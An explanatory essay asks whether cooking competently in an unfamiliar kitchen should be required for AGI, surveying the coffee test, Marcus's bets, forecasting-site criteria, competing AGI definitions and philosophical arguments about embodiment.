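# Should a robot that can cook in any kitchen be a necessary condition for AGI?

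## What is the kitchen test, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. The standard example of what doesn't qualify is a chess program that beats every grandmaster but can do nothing else. Researchers have proposed many tests for AGI, but there is no agreed way to recognise it. One proposal is the kitchen test, in which a robot must cook competently in an arbitrary kitchen it has not seen before.

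Cooking draws on both digital and physical capability. Digital capability is what a system can do through text, images, code and a computer, without moving anything. Physical capability, which some writers call embodied capability, is what a system can do by sensing and moving things through a robot body. A system might be superb at planning a menu for a guest with a nut allergy, which is a digital task, but have no way even to attempt boning the chicken, which is a physical one. Whether such a system could still be an AGI depends on the role of the kitchen test in the argument.

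### Requirement, guarantee or evidence

A necessary condition is one that must be met for a label to apply. A ticket is necessary for winning a lottery, though nearly everyone who holds one loses. A sufficient condition guarantees that the label applies. Being a mother is sufficient for being a parent, but it isn't necessary, because fathers are parents too. Evidence only makes it more or less likely that the label applies. A wet pavement in the morning is evidence of rain overnight, but a street-cleaning lorry could have wetted it, and the pavement under an awning stays dry when it rains.

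If cooking is necessary for AGI, a machine that proves theorems and runs companies but cannot cook is not an AGI. If cooking is sufficient, a robot that cooks well is an AGI even if it can do nothing else. If cooking is evidence of AGI, passing the test raises the probability that a machine is general. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely general machines are to pass than narrow ones.

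Passing the kitchen test can be stronger evidence than failing it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all general systems would pass, because the rest have no suitable body, and that one narrow system in a hundred would. A pass then favours generality by 50 to 1 (0.5 against 0.01), while a failure favours narrowness by only about 2 to 1 (0.99 against 0.5). Making the test a necessary condition for AGI means claiming that no general system would ever fail it, which is a much stronger claim than the people who invented the test made for it.

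### Wozniak's cup of coffee

The idea began with a remark about coffee by Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple. According to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), he doubted, in an interview published in *PC World* in July 2007, that any robot would ever be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In that account, the remark was a prediction about robots and did not include a theory of intelligence. *What Does 'The Woz' Want?* (Weber, 2015) describes Wozniak later challenging entrepreneurs at a Chicago trade show to build a robot that could come into his own house and brew a perfect cup. Computerworld reported that he wanted to design one himself.

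Other people turned the remark into a test. In October 2009 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised a workshop at the University of Tennessee to sketch a roadmap towards AGI. One participant then wrote up a "Wozniak Test", with rules, in *AGI Roadmap meeting*, from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that tries to anticipate new technologies. Adams and colleagues adopted the rules almost unchanged.

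The robot starts at the front door of a typical house or flat. It has to ring or knock, explain itself to the householder, and go in once invited. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI. The robot must then find the kitchen, find the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. Adams and colleagues add some smaller skills the task requires, such as following a pointed finger, not bumping into the pets, realising it has knocked at the wrong house, and knowing that a drip pot still works without its top while a percolator does not.

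In the Foresight Institute write-up, the participant's argument for using coffee-making as a test of general intelligence was partly economic. Engineers could hand-code most of the skills involved, but if they only wanted coffee, it would be much cheaper to build a coffee maker into the robot. So the only economical way to pass is to give the robot general learning skills, which would also let it pick up any similar chore. The write-up also compares the robot with a ten-year-old, who after perhaps a week of practice in various homes could manage in the great majority of others.

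This is a decent argument, but it depends on cost, and a company with enough money and a strong wish to pass the test could build a robot specifically to make coffee. The argument also treats success as evidence of general learning skills without giving any reason to think that a machine that can't make coffee lacks them.

The proposers were not entirely consistent about the test's role. The Foresight Institute write-up calls it a *pons asinorum* for embodied AGI, after the old nickname for a proposition in Euclid that weak students could not get past, which sounds like a requirement. Adams and colleagues call it an equivalent of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Both descriptions keep the qualifier "embodied", so they leave open whether AGI must have a body. Coffee-making was one of seven scenarios on the 2012 roadmap, and another, working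 through the school reading curriculum, required no body. The roadmap also states that its lists of competencies and design criteria for AGI are most likely neither necessary nor sufficient.

A second piece, Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis*, places the coffee test within an older and broader proposal, the "employment test" that Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, suggested in 2005. Nilsson's test measures progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included paralegal and computer programmer, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper and housekeeping cleaner. He thought human-level AI would necessarily imply the automation of most paid tasks, so a system that did nearly every job except cooking would meet his condition.

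The common version of the coffee test requires less than the 2012 one. In an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, a machine must enter an average American home, find the coffee machine, the coffee and a mug, add water and push the right buttons. This version leaves out the householder, the conversation with her and the question of taste. Gunz (2026), in an investor's blog post titled *The robot coffee test*, quotes a harder version that involves three unfamiliar places and allows no mistakes. Two people who disagree about whether a robot has passed "the coffee test" may have different versions in mind.

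### Marcus's competent cook

In *Interpreting and Executing Recipes with a Cooking Robot*, Bollini, Tellex and colleagues (2015) called a robot chef a grand challenge for robotics, because cooking matters in the home and because a kitchen is a semi-structured place for testing algorithms for seeing and handling things. Their reasons were practical and did not depend on any view about AGI.

The kitchen test came out of a 2022 exchange between Elon Musk and Gary Marcus about when AGI would arrive. At the end of May, Musk wrote that 2029 felt like a pivotal year and that he would "be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" (quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet*, 2022). The next day, Marcus offered him a bet in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New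 York University and a long-standing critic of companies' claims about AI.

A bet on AGI needs a definition, and Marcus took the term to cover any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. There is nothing about bodies in this, and rival definitions differ on the point. To make the definition testable he adapted a list that he had just drawn up with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. It has five predictions about what AI will *not* be able to do in 2029:

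1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language specification, or by working with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together.
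5. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

Marcus arranged these from the easiest for most people to those that require a lot of expertise. Cooking comes third, harder than following a novel and easier than writing a large program. He did not claim that the order would be the same for machines. He described the cook as an extension of Wozniak's benchmark. Other parts of the letter may explain why he chose a kitchen. His main complaint about the AI of the time was that it handled rare and unexpected situations badly. He also thought a general-purpose domestic robot would need far more intelligence than a self-driving car, since every home is different and has its own hazards, while roads are much alike from town to town.

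The stake was $100,000. Musk, or anyone else who took the bet, would win if AI managed at least three of the five in 2029, and Marcus would win otherwise. Marcus argued that if AI managed only one or two, nobody could say that the "general" in artificial general intelligence had arrived. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, describe how the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the original sum and other backers brought the pool to $500,000 within days. Musk had not replied when they wrote, nor when Marcus updated his letter on 7 June. In June 2024, Marcus clarified that a single system had to manage three of the five.

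Cooking was not necessary under these terms. Of the sixteen ways to achieve at least three of the five tasks, five leave out the kitchen. The other four tasks are all digital, so a system with no body could win the bet, while a robot that could cook and do only one other task would lose it. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that AI would have to clear at least three of the five to count as AGI. Like Nilsson, they set a requirement on the total and not on any single item.

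### How the kitchen dropped out of the bets

Kitchens came up again in 2024, after Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against it, and the investor Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. A few days later, his *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* listed things that ordinary people do and that he seriously doubted AI would do by then, including walking into random kitchens and making coffee or breakfast, cleaning unfamiliar homes, babysitting, and riding a mountain bike along forest trails.

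This wager is the closest Marcus came to making the kitchen a requirement. He read Musk as saying that AI would do *any* intellectual work that any human can do. One counterexample would refute that claim, so Marcus would have won the money if the AI failed at a single task that the best humans could do. But the wager was about "intellectual work", and it is far from obvious that making breakfast counts. The claim was also about machines that outdo every human, which is a higher standard than Marcus's own definition of AGI from two years earlier.

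On 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* announced a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage on ten tasks, which no longer included the kitchen test. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expected much faster progress than Marcus did. If AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. A single system need not do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide, considering whether each task is feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

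Marcus and Brundage built the list for their bet from two earlier lists by Marcus. It includes all of his five predictions from 2022 except the one about cooking. From his 2024 list, they kept video games, obituaries, legal briefs and prize-winning books, screenplays and science, but dropped driving, cleaning, childcare and making breakfast. They say they excluded physical action, "such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen", because they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

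Those reasons are practical, and neither man argues that cooking is irrelevant to general intelligence. Still, both agreed that eight of the ten would be strong evidence that the "general" in AGI had been achieved. Marcus could hardly have agreed to that if he thought a machine had to cook to qualify.

### The strictest version

"Competent cook" and "arbitrary kitchen" are loose phrases, and a forecasting question needs something that a judge can apply. Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probabilities of future events, carries one on exactly this prediction, Barnett, in *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, with a deadline of 1 January 2030. In October 2024 its forecasters gave the cook a 27% chance while giving 96% to the achievement of more than two of Marcus's five, so they evidently saw that one did not need the other. The prediction market Manifold's *Will an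 AI be able to work as a competent cook* reproduces the resolution criteria, which ask for a public and credible demonstration. They go well past the 2012 rules for coffee in most respects:

| | Coffee test (2012 rules) | Metaculus cook |
|---|---|---|
| Places | One unfamiliar house | At least three kitchens not seen in training |
| Task | Coffee, to the householder's taste | At least twenty non-trivial dishes |
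| Failures | No stated rate | At most 1% |
| Learning on site | Asking the householder | Up to one week |
| Speed | No limit | At most 130% of a professional cook's average time |
| Dealing with people | Has to talk its way in, ask and serve | None specified |

The dishes have to come from an ordinary cookbook, combine at least three ingredients, and involve more than putting food on a plate and microwaving it. The robot fails if anything stops it from producing the intended dish in an edible and familiar form. Under the speed rule, a meal that takes a professional thirty minutes may take the robot thirty-nine.

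The 1% limit is the strictest part of the test, because one ruined dish in a demonstration of twenty is a failure rate of 5%, so the robot has to get all twenty right. It would also have to get every dish right out of sixty, which is the total if the rule means twenty in each kitchen. Even a perfect run of twenty would be weak evidence that the robot meets the limit, since a robot that spoils one dish in twenty on average would still have about a 36% chance of achieving it. A judge who wanted to be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1% would need to see around 300 dishes in a row come out right. The criteria leave the final decision to the discretion of Metaculus's administrators.

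Making coffee once shows that a robot can do one short task in one unfamiliar place, and it may have been lucky. The Manifold text describes work closer to a regular cooking job, in which the robot makes many dishes in different kitchens with very few mistakes and serves the food warm. It is more forgiving in one respect, because the robot gets a week to learn where things are and how the appliances work, and a new human cook would also need some time for this. The coffee robot has to succeed on its first visit, in the home of a stranger who may not want it there.

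## Do definitions of AGI include physical work?

People use "AGI" to mean either a machine that can do manual jobs as well as desk jobs or one that need only have the breadth of a human mind. The kitchen test would make the first meaning concrete but add a requirement to the second. Some definitions can be read either way, and people on each side claim that theirs is the original meaning.

### Definitions that leave out the body

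Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, exclude physical abilities most explicitly. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They measure this using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts the results of about a century of human mental testing into broad abilities. Their score gives equal weight to ten of these, including general knowledge, reasoning, working memory and visual processing. A system that scores 100% counts as an AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

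"A Definition of AGI" gives no credit for cooking. It leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" (actuators are the parts of a robot that move it, such as motors). One common-sense question is whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, but the closest the tests get to handling an object is moving a pointer, such as a virtual mouse, quickly and accurately.

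The theory did not require leaving out physical abilities, since fuller versions of it also list touch, movement and motor coordination. The stated reason, that motor skill is a matter of hardware, is also a little too simple. Motor skill depends on more than the quality of an actuator, since a concert pianist and a beginner have much the same hands. One can still leave motor skill out of a definition of general intelligence, but the reason would have to be that it is a different kind of ability.

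Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors. Three years after he put the competent cook on his list, he signed a definition under which a machine could be an AGI without doing any physical work. That is consistent with his own 2022 definition, which did not mention bodies either.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance ranges from no better than an unskilled person to better than everyone. Systems count as general rather than narrow if they can do a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues think physical ability makes a system more general but "should not be considered a necessary prerequisite" for AGI. They allow that a system might need a body to reach AGI if it can't gain some knowledge of the world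 without one.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, required AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. This presumably excludes cooking, but "mainly" leaves some occupations hard to classify, such as surgery, where people work with their hands but spend years learning what to do with them. The standard for non-physical work is strict, since a machine that was only average at a single desk job would not qualify.

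A purely digital standard can also be quite low. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person could do easily:

- pass a fairly modest version of the Turing test;
- get at least 90% on sentences where only common sense shows what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
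- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

One system has to do all four and be integrated enough to explain its answers. The text calls such a system "an artificial general intelligence". Metaculus now calls it "weakly general AI".

### Definitions that require manual work

Metaculus has a harder question about the first "general AI system", and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces its criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. It must also average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in each subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. Finally, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something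 equivalent, from instructions written for people.

Metaculus defines the general AI as a "single unified software system" that must be able to build the car "when equipped with appropriate actuators", so the robot hardware is not part of the AI and someone else can supply it. One successful build is enough, which is far less demanding than the twenty dishes and 1% failure rate in Metaculus's question about the cook. No public build is required, because a credible statement from the developers can also settle the question. A system could meet all these criteria without being able to cook even a simple dish.

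In July 2026, Metaculus's forecasters expected this system about four years after the weakly general one. This system must also meet harder criteria for conversation, knowledge and programming, so the gap doesn't measure how much difficulty physical work adds.

Nilsson's employment test covers much more manual work. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all the jobs on his list. In a reply quoted by Foresight Institute, he asked what else human-level AI could mean, given that "humans do all of those things". Three years later, his lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), included the same sample of jobs and presented the employment test beside the Turing test as a way to tell whether a computer is intelligent. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson's test requires the ability to do the work, even if employers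 haven't actually replaced anyone. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, leaned towards this test as its own working definition.

Nilsson's condition was only that machines could do *most* paid tasks, and his sample of 22 occupations allows a rough check of whether a system with no body could meet it. Eight of the occupations are plainly manual: housekeeping cleaner, roofer's helper, farm worker, dishwasher, home health aide, small-engine repairer, machine assembler and hand packer. A bodiless system that did all the others would cover 14 of the 22, or 64%. But four of those 14 (library assistant, tour guide, security guard and retail salesperson) usually involve being there in person, and without them the system would cover only 10, or 45%. I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because the sample was only an illustration and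 does not weight jobs by how many people do them. They do show that a system that can only use a computer might or might not meet the condition, depending on how we count jobs that are usually done in person.

The roadmap by Adams and colleagues is harder to classify than its coffee test suggests. They describe the goal as human-level performance across "the full breadth of cognitive and intellectual abilities", which seems to cover only mental work. But their map labels the end point with Nilsson's name, and one of their 14 areas of competence is "actuation", which includes physical skills, tool use and navigation. They list touch, taste and smell under perception.

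Adams and colleagues were also willing to postpone the physical part. In some of their scenarios, engineers may replace vision and fine motor control with a rough substitute or a person. An AI might attend a real high school as an avatar on a big screen, while hidden staff recognise speech and gestures for it if necessary. They mention the argument that AGI may need a body like ours, and reply that researchers should get on with the rest until someone can build one. That decision about the order of research leaves open whether a system that never acquired the physical skills would count as AGI.

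Some researchers give the physical version a separate name. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world" and distinguishes them from digital AI. Its long-term aim is "physical artificial general intelligence", or Physical AGI. Such a system has to act on the world, but the word "physical" would hardly be needed if plain "AGI" already included this. The same applies to the word "embodied" in the 2012 description of coffee-making as a test for "embodied" AGI.

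### Definitions that fit either reading

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify whether this includes physical work. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, remembers a stronger definition. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that when the company started, AGI meant a system that could do "any economically valuable task at human performance or better".

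Karpathy's version covers "any" economically valuable task, rather than "most" of them. People pay cooks, so cooking is such a task, and passing the kitchen test would be a necessary condition for AGI. So would the ability to do roofing, dentistry and every other paid task, and no single human meets that standard.

Under the charter's definition, the answer depends on how much of the economy is desk work. Karpathy guessed that a person could do about 10% to 20% of work entirely from home, though he said he didn't know the numbers. If he is right, a system confined to a computer falls far short of "most". *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) gave a higher estimate of 37% of American jobs, which accounted for 46% of wages, still slightly under half. Read literally, then, the charter probably doesn't yet count a machine with no body as AGI. But this follows from the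 present mix of jobs, not from anything about intelligence, and the answer would change if desk work came to account for 55% of wages.

The neutrality of the measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, in *Universal Intelligence*, goes deeper. In their set-up an agent and an environment take turns. The agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number, and responds with an action. This repeats, and a good agent collects a lot of reward. Its intelligence is

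Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent, and E contains every environment that a computer program could generate, with rewards scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates μ, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. An agent's intelligence is therefore the reward it can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

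The formula can apply to a robot. Camera images can be the observations, motor commands can be the actions, and burning an omelette can lower the reward. A kitchen simulated in enough detail is one of the environments in E, so an agent that can cook there scores higher than an otherwise identical agent that can't.

The formula doesn't require a robot either. It gives a score with no pass mark, so no single environment can be compulsory. The kitchen would also count for almost nothing. If its shortest description took a million bits, total failure there would lower the agent's score by at most 2^(−1,000,000). The formula also can't represent a lack of hands, because it assumes the agent can send any action an environment accepts, and measures how well it chooses them. The Ferrari criterion is similar in that someone else supplies the arms.

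We can't conclude much about kitchens from this, because nobody can compute K exactly for every environment, and so nobody can work out a real system's score. More relevantly, Adams and colleagues objected that the measure ignores the "human-level" part of human-level AGI. People do best in the sort of environment in which human intelligence develops. Ben Goertzel and others have proposed variants that allow for this bias. If we weighted environments by how much they resemble ordinary human life, kitchens would count for a good deal, but that result would depend on the weights, which someone has to choose.

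The roboticist Rodney Brooks says it is "a murky question" what "a AGI agent or robot" must be able to do. The phrase "agent or robot" leaves open whether AGI needs a body, and I suspect many people who use the term AGI have never needed to decide.

### Which meaning came first?

Karpathy says the first concession people make is to take out "all the physical stuff" and talk only about digital knowledge work, which he calls "a pretty major concession" from the original definition of AGI. Patel did the same a few minutes later. He described AGI as a thing that would do everything, excluded physical work in passing, and then asked why AI companies earn so much of their money from coding.

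Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), also complain that people have redefined AGI, but they give a different original meaning. Citing Legg and Hutter, they say the term meant robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks. They wrote the essay, published in Marcus's newsletter, in reply to a *Nature* article that claimed AGI had already arrived. They object to defining AGI by benchmark scores or by the share of useful human work a machine can do, but they don't complain that physical tasks have been dropped.

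Karpathy considers the economic definition the original and wants to keep it. He says people later made up "all kinds of other definitions", but Quattrociocchi and colleagues treat economic definitions as one of the later inventions.

The economic approach to defining AGI and the idea of testing a mind without a body are both older than OpenAI. Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005, two years before Legg and Hutter published their formula. He called his target "human-level AI", but MIRI treated that as another name for AGI. Turing recommended his test in 1950 partly because it drew "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities" of a person.

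The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is ambiguous about physical work. Mark Gubrud used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security to describe systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Those operations include a great deal of physical work, but a system that only planned and gave orders might also fit the description.

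By 2013 MIRI was using both approaches. It listed four possible tests for AGI in what it took to be increasing order of difficulty: a Turing test, the coffee test, a robot that enrols at a university and earns a degree, and Nilsson's employment test. The first needs no body, the next two require a robot, and Nilsson's might or might not. But MIRI's general description of the concept, "efficient cross-domain optimization", is as neutral about bodies as Legg and Hutter's formula. MIRI also wrote that if a robot could pass the coffee test, "perhaps we should consider it to have general intelligence", which again treats passing as evidence of AGI and not as a requirement.

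I think one old meaning of AGI included physical work and another didn't, and that until recently few people had to choose between them. The choice made little practical difference when no machine could do the work that either meaning required.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Moving the goalposts means changing a standard because someone is about to meet it, or to help them meet it. To show that people have done this, we need to know how they defined AGI before and why they changed their definition. A difference between two people's definitions isn't enough.

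The charge against those who dropped physical work from the definition has some merit. Morris and colleagues observed in the same discussion that physical abilities seemed to be lagging behind the rest, and it's convenient for AI developers if the definition omits what their machines do worst. In *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, a blog reply to the Patel interview, Miessler concedes that Karpathy's is "a good pure definition". He prefers one based on knowledge work, which he says he has used since 2023, because he worries about knowledge workers being replaced. That is a sensible reason to want a term for the narrower capability, but it doesn't show that "AGI" already meant that.

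However, some definitions that exclude physical work are still hard to meet, which counts against the charge that they were written to help AI qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded physical abilities and still gave GPT-5 only 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires excellence in every desk job. The charge fits best when someone keeps the phrase "economically valuable work", counts only desk work without saying so, and declares that an AI has met the definition.

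Physical tests, too, can stop seeming like good evidence of AGI once machines pass them, as chess did. MIRI recalls that Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and that when machines did win at chess, AGI still looked decades away. It adds that an AI scientist in the 1960s might well have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, since driving means acting quickly in a complicated and uncertain world. Google's engineers then got their car to drive partly by mapping almost every road in advance, which MIRI counts as a kind of cheat. If a robot cooked using a similar trick, people would probably demand a new test.

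Metaculus's change of name is a small example of the standard for AGI rising. When the question opened, a system that met the four digital criteria counted as an "artificial general intelligence", but it now counts only as a "weakly general" one. Metaculus had a fair reason for the change, since those criteria were never very demanding, but a developer who had aimed at the original wording could reasonably feel cheated.

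Karpathy and Nilsson can't be accused of adding physical work to their definitions in response to AI progress. Karpathy says he has kept to one definition throughout, and Nilsson listed manual jobs long before machines could do much office work. Someone who accepted a digital standard five years ago and only now requires cooking is in a weaker position. So is anyone who cites Marcus as the authority for that requirement, because he made cooking optional in 2022, left it out of his bet in 2024 and signed a definition without it in 2025.

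Of all these definitions, only Karpathy's "any" clearly makes cooking compulsory. Several others do shut out a system that has no access to a body, as the last column shows:

| Definition | Decisive words | Could a system with no body qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors" | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | "wide range of non-physical tasks" | Yes |
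| Forecasting Research Institute | every mainly non-physical occupation | Yes |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | four tasks, all digital | Yes |
| Manifold's copy of Metaculus, "general" | "general robotic capabilities" | No, but the body can be borrowed |
| Nilsson | "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans" | Doubtful; depends on what counts as most jobs |
| Adams and colleagues | "cognitive and intellectual abilities", with Nilsson's test as the end point | Doubtful, for the same reason |
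| *Physical AI*, "Physical AGI" | "act upon the physical world" | No |
| OpenAI's charter | "most economically valuable work" | Probably not with today's mix of jobs |
| Karpathy, speaking to Patel | "any economically valuable task" | No |
| Legg and Hutter | expected reward across all computable environments | There is no pass mark, so the question doesn't arise |

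## Does general intelligence require a body?

Someone who says that an AGI must be able to cook may only be choosing a definition. But some researchers think that nothing can be generally intelligent without a body, and if they are right, the definitions that leave out physical work describe something impossible. "Intelligence needs a body" can mean three different things:

- The *acquisition claim*: a system can become generally intelligent only by learning through a body.
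- The *constitution claim*: having a body is part of what general intelligence is, so nothing without one has it.
- The *control claim*: a generally intelligent system must be able to control a body.

Only the control claim directly supports the kitchen test, because cooking is one way of controlling a body. But the claim does not show that cooking in particular is necessary, since a system that could fly a drone through a forest would control a body of sorts and might still be unable to cook.

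Under the acquisition claim, a system would need a body at some point in its training. Engineers could then copy the trained software to a server with no cameras or arms, and it would still be generally intelligent, much as someone who learned to add on an abacus can still add without one. The claim would not make cooking a requirement, but it would make failure in a kitchen more informative, because a system that has never handled anything would lack experience that general intelligence depends on.

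The constitution claim does exclude the copy on the server. But it requires only a body, and most creatures that have one can't cook, including dolphins and people who never learned how.

### The case for a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early case against bodiless AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), drawing on the work of Martin Heidegger. David Chalmers writes in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024) that the critique centres on embodied know-how, as distinct from knowledge of facts. Dreyfus later called this know-how skilled coping. For example, an experienced cook turns down the heat when the butter starts to smell wrong, without consulting a rule, and probably couldn't write out a complete set of rules if asked. Dreyfus thought that explicit rules and facts only make sense against a background of such skill, so a program that contained only rules and facts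 would always be incomplete.

The argument from skilled coping is the classic argument closest to the kitchen test. If skilled coping is a large part of intelligence, a machine that has none isn't generally intelligent. But the argument doesn't require any particular skill, so a violinist who can't cook still counts as coping skilfully.

Dreyfus was also attacking programs whose rules people had written by hand. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, learns from examples. Chalmers cites recent work suggesting that it is surprisingly easy to adapt what a text-only model has learned to controlling a body, with only brief extra training. One interpretation he offers is that the model had already learned from text much of the background that Dreyfus thought a computer would lack. That would seriously weaken Dreyfus's argument, though a model that adapts easily may still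 control a body clumsily.

Rodney Brooks reached a related view by building robots. AI researchers of the time usually gave their programs tidy descriptions of the world to reason about, and assumed that a vision system would one day supply the same descriptions. Brooks thought this assumption skipped most of the problem. In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), he pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move about than to get from there to language and expert knowledge. He concluded that reasoning must be fairly simple once a creature can move and react. He wanted researchers to build complete robots that sensed and acted in the real world, starting with very simple ones.

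Brooks's best-known example comes from the title of an earlier paper, *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without playing chess, but they don't show that a chess player needs a body. They also can't cook, so the example gives little support to the kitchen test. The evolutionary argument also has a weakness, because how long an ability took to evolve is a poor guide to how hard it is to engineer. Language models, for example, learned to write without first learning to walk. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from Brown University, grants that these models have by many measures passed the Turing test and can produce a sonnet on demand, but denies that fluency is enough for intelligence.

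Much of Brooks's writing was advice about how to do research, which one can reject without deciding what intelligence is. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, agreed for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments. It proposed using operating systems and databases, since experiments there are cheaper and avoid many side issues about perception and movement. Brooks later set out a plan that did assume something like the acquisition claim. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) described a robot with vision, hearing and dexterous hands that would learn to "think" by building on its bodily experiences to do increasingly abstract tasks. Success would have shown that abstract thought can develop from bodily experience, but not that this is the only way it can develop.

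Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked in 1990 how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself, a question known as the symbol grounding problem. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) recounts his comparison with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up one word after another indefinitely without learning what any of them refers to, because each definition contains only more Chinese words. Harnad's answer was that symbols need a sensory connection to the things they stand for. A model trained only on text has learned that the word "fire" goes with heat, smoke and danger, but it has had no sensory contact with fire. In 2024 Harnad argued that adding pictures to the training data doesn't solve the problem, because the model encodes the pictures statistically too and so ends up with a Chinese-image dictionary.

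If Harnad is right, a text-only system doesn't understand what it writes, which would be a much more basic failing than being unable to cook. But his argument doesn't require much of a body. Eyes and ears provide plenty of sensory connections, and a camera and a thermometer might be enough to ground the word "simmering". Some later writers think more is needed. Chalmers quotes the psychologists Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who think that word meaning needs grounding in "perception and action", so understanding "whisk" might require handling one. Even this wouldn't require skill, since a toddler who bangs a whisk on a saucepan has both perceived it and acted on it.

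### Can there be thought without a body?

Chalmers argues that thinking does not require ever having had the capacity to sense. He includes bodily senses, such as the feeling of where one's limbs are, and says the argument works just as well for the capacity to move. He imagines a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental images. It might start by judging that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Nothing in this description is obviously contradictory. Chalmers holds that anything we can coherently conceive of is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise, so he looks for such a reason in the main theories that tie thought to the senses or the body.

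He finds that each theory has a strong and a weak form. The embodied-mind thesis, for example, is that bodily processes partly make up *all* thinking in its strong form and *some* thinking in its weak form. A pure thinker is impossible only if a strong form is true, but the evidence mostly supports the weak forms. It is plausible that thinking about red involves something visual, but much less plausible that thinking about the number two involves the body.

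Chalmers also argues that a pure thinker's thought would be limited. It couldn't fully grasp the concepts of red, pain, or bodily actions such as walking and dancing, and it couldn't know how to ride a bicycle. If it could also read and write, it might come to think about Barack Obama or water, because the people it learned the words from are in contact with those things. Its grasp of colours and bodily movement would still be only partial and second-hand.

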